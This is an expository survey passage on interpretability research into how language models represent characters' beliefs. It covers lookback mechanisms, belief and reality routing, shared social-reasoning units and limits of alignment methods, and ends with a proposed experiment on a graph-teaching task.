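1. It tags each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle alongside the tag for the drink. The tags for Bob and the bottle work like an address.
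3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their tags to the end of the prompt. These copies work as a pointer, and attention finds the drink with the matching address and brings back its tag, "first drink".
4. It uses the tag "first drink" as a new pointer to fetch the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback, because the model leaves information where it first appeared and retrieves it from there when a question requires it.

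The best evidence comes from an interchange experiment, in which the researchers copied the activity at the last token of a donor prompt into the run on an original story. In the original, the question is about Carla's cup, and the answer is coffee, the second drink. In the donor, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the answer is tea, the first drink.

After layer 56, copying changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 pairs of stories, so by then the activity contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, copying consistently changed the answer to beer. Beer is the first drink in the original story but isn't the right answer in either run, so the copied activity seems to have represented "first drink", as the account predicts. Other interchanges located the order tags on the characters and objects at layers 20 to 34, and the addresses stored with the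 drinks at layers 33 to 38.

In some stories, one character could see the other. If Bob can see Carla, he should know what is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues gave the model a story in which the character in the question could not see the other, and copied in activity from a version in which that character could.

| Where they copied activity | Layers at which "unknown" changed to the drink |
|---|---|
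| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both places | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing only one place had no effect. This fits another lookback, in which an address in the sentence has to match a pointer in the question. The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but think it is the order tag of the character being observed.

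The results were similar in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The interchanges used only stories that the model had answered correctly. The main model answered 95% of the stories without the extra sentence correctly, and 92% of those with it. None of the three models could consistently solve the stories about who sees whom when there were three characters.

The researchers also found preliminary evidence of lookbacks in the dataset that includes the Noor story. The order tags appeared at similar layers but in different parts of the activity, so an edit that changes beliefs in one kind of story might not work in another.

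### One slot for belief and reality

In the lookback stories without observation, characters have either a true belief or no belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies stories in which a character has a false belief. For example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red. The model has to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's real colour.

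Steele and colleagues searched the activity of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B for a small set of directions that controlled the answer. When they copied only the activity along these directions from a story with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour. They call this part of the activity a value slot.

A slot found using questions about belief also controlled answers to questions about reality, and vice versa. Its effect on the other kind of question was 87% to 95% as strong as its effect on the kind used to find it, compared with about 3% for a random slice. The slot therefore holds a colour but does not mark it as Anna's belief or as the truth.

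The distinction appears at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. They took a model's activity from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object in a third colour, and copied part of it into a question that the model would otherwise answer with the real colour. In every case, all the models answered with the colour that the character in the question's story believed the object to be. If the copied activity had carried a colour, they would have answered with the third colour. A separate reality router had the opposite effect. Using the wrong router recovered at most 28% of the effect.

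Because a successful interchange might work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, the researchers also removed each router during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random slice of the same size made almost no difference.

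This study also gives an example of why a probe is not enough to conclude that a model separates belief from reality. In an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the colour word could identify perfectly whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the slot that controls the answer doesn't use that difference.

Steele and colleagues compared beliefs stated in the story with beliefs the model has to infer. In an inferred case, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about 99% of the time. In the models without instruction tuning, a slot found with stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and a slot found with inferred beliefs controlled stated ones, at 74% to 97% of full strength. The lookback could put the inferred belief into the slot, but the researchers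 did not trace that step inside the network.

The stories were very uniform, and nearly all the answers were colours. One control for unwanted side effects also failed in the Qwen models, apparently because the copied activity differed slightly from anything the models would normally produce. Still, the main result held in three model families and when materials replaced colours.

### Does the model represent a belief or retrieve a sentence?

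In the simplest lookback stories, retrieving a sentence is enough. The model matches "Bob" and "bottle" to the sentence in which Bob filled the bottle, and the same steps could answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which is not a question about belief. The model can also answer "unknown" about the cup without modelling Bob's ignorance, because no sentence connects Bob with the cup.

The stories about who saw what are better evidence. Both painters' actions are in the text, but Carol's belief depends on which painter she saw. The model's internal state therefore varies with what Carol had a chance to learn, and interventions show that the model uses that state to answer. This result meets two parts of the working definition of explicit representation, at least for simple stories, though a minimal theory of mind would be enough to produce it.

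One objection is that the model may assemble this state only when asked about it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) supports this using texts about boxes whose contents change. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B could not consistently read the contents of all the boxes at the end of the question. The model combined the information about a box only after the question had named it, so it apparently doesn't keep track of the whole situation as it reads.

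Under the working definition, a teacher who works out what a learner knows only when it is time to give advice can still represent that knowledge. It matters more whether the same state would also guide other answers, such as a prediction of the learner's next path. There is less evidence for this. Steele and colleagues did not ask what Anna would do, and Zhu and colleagues found a direction that improved predictions of action only modestly.

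### Shared machinery across social tasks

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, examined on a larger scale whether language models reuse the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. Pragmatic reasoning means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatic score better than its score on general language tests did.

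General ability could produce much of that correlation, so the researchers also intervened in 20 models. They borrowed a method from brain imaging that compares activity during closely matched tasks. For example, one story leaves a character with a false belief about where his keys are, while another describes an out-of-date printed bus timetable. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a mind. The researchers identified the units (single elements of a layer's output) that responded most differently to the two kinds of story and set them to zero, up to 1% of all units. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units that barely distinguished the stories.

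| Task | Drop after removing theory-of-mind units | How much larger than the drop after removing control units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Pragmatic reasoning | 0.30 | 0.07 |

These figures are coefficients from a regression that combined all the models and all the ways of choosing units. Both drops were reliably but only slightly larger than those in the control condition, and only some ways of choosing units produced the difference. The effect on pragmatic reasoning was not reliably larger than the effect on general language tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

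Removing the theory-of-mind units hurt the models' object tracking about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. Perhaps all three tasks depend on keeping track of who did what to which object. The lookback mechanism would help with that, and it is not specific to minds. So even if a model reuses the same units on many social tasks, those units may not represent mental states.

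### When an alignment proves too little

A researcher who claims that "this activity means 'first drink'" is matching part of a network to a variable in a simpler algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such matches become trivial if the map between activity and variables can be arbitrarily complex, because under reasonable assumptions any neural network can then be mapped to any algorithm.

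A complex enough map can do the inference itself, as flexible translators could with the untrained networks that Mikulik and colleagues tested. Even if a teacher's activity recorded only the path and the rewards, such a map could calculate the posterior from them, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the teacher had computed it.

Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps. But this assumes that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues argue that without such an assumption there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Steele and colleagues respond to the proof by citing results that a merely convenient map probably would not produce, such as a slot found with belief questions that also controls answers about reality. Their removal of the routers during ordinary runs also supports their response. The problem applies less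 to the experiments in which Prakash and colleagues copied a token's entire activity, because these did not require fitting a map.

Another limit is that nearly all of these experiments concern beliefs that the text states or that follow from what a character saw, whereas the teacher in the graph task has to infer what a learner knows from what the learner did. In the closest story task, Zhu and colleagues had models infer a belief from an action. The models did poorly. Even when steered with a direction found on that task, Mistral got both versions of a story right only 41% of the time.

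The questions also reveal what the model needs to think about. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into deciding whether and how deeply to consider another mind, and then drawing the right inference. They argue that most tests of language models cover only the inference, because a question about what Bob believes makes it obvious that his beliefs matter. In the graph task, by contrast, the teacher has to give an edge, and can do so without considering the learner's knowledge.

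### An experiment on the graph task

Researchers could apply these methods to a language model while it teaches. Qwen3-Next 80B would be a good candidate, because its weights are public and the Bayes Optimal Teacher described its choices better than the heuristics did.

The researcher would first simulate learners with different knowledge and train a probe for each edge to predict whether the learner lacks it. The labels would be what each simulated learner knew. The model isn't given this information, so a probe can at best recover the posterior probability.

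The test problems would have to vary this probability independently of the path and the value of the advice. On the small graph, for instance, if D were worth 0 instead of 3, the path S-A-C would no longer show that the learner lacks A-D, so the probe's output should change. Raising E from 5 to 10 should leave the output unchanged, because it affects only the value of the advice.

The researcher would then alter the state that the probe had found and see whether the advice changed. For the three states of knowledge that fit the path S-A-C, the Bayes Optimal Teacher's advice would change as follows:

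| What the edited state says the learner knows | E worth 3 | E worth 5 | E worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | A-D | A-D | B-E or S-B |
| S-B but not B-E | A-D | B-E | B-E |
| B-E but not S-B | A-D | S-B | S-B |
| Neither | A-D | A-D | A-D |

When E is worth 3 points, no edit should change what the model reveals, because revealing A-D gains 2 points and completing the path to E would gain only 1. If the edit for "S-B but not B-E" still made the model reveal B-E, the edited state would probably encode the recommendation itself.

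An interchange could test this more sharply. In the donor prompt, E is worth 3 and an extra sentence says that the learner knows S-B. In the original prompt, E is worth 5 and that sentence is missing. The best advice is A-D in both. If the researcher copies only the state for the learner's knowledge from the donor into the original, the best advice becomes B-E, which is the right answer to neither prompt. Copying a recommendation, or the value of each piece of advice, would leave the answer at A-D. The "beer" result was good evidence for the lookback for the same reason.

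To meet the last part of the working definition, the same edit should also change the model's answers to other questions. Suppose the question is what the learner will do after hearing about B-E, with E at 5. Before the edit, the model should give the learner only a 1/3 chance of reaching E. After the edit for "S-B but not B-E", it should predict that the learner will reach E. The model should still report that the learner's first path was S-A-C, because the edit is meant to change what the model infers from the path, not its record of the path.

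If the advice didn't change, the researcher could not yet conclude that the model ignores what the learner knows. The original path and rewards would still be in the prompt, so later layers might read them again and undo the edit. Prakash and colleagues found that editing one place in a model could have no effect until they edited another to match. If the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an edge, that text could also carry its conclusions forward. The researcher would have to make the edit before the model wrote anything about the learner and maintain it until the model made its choice.
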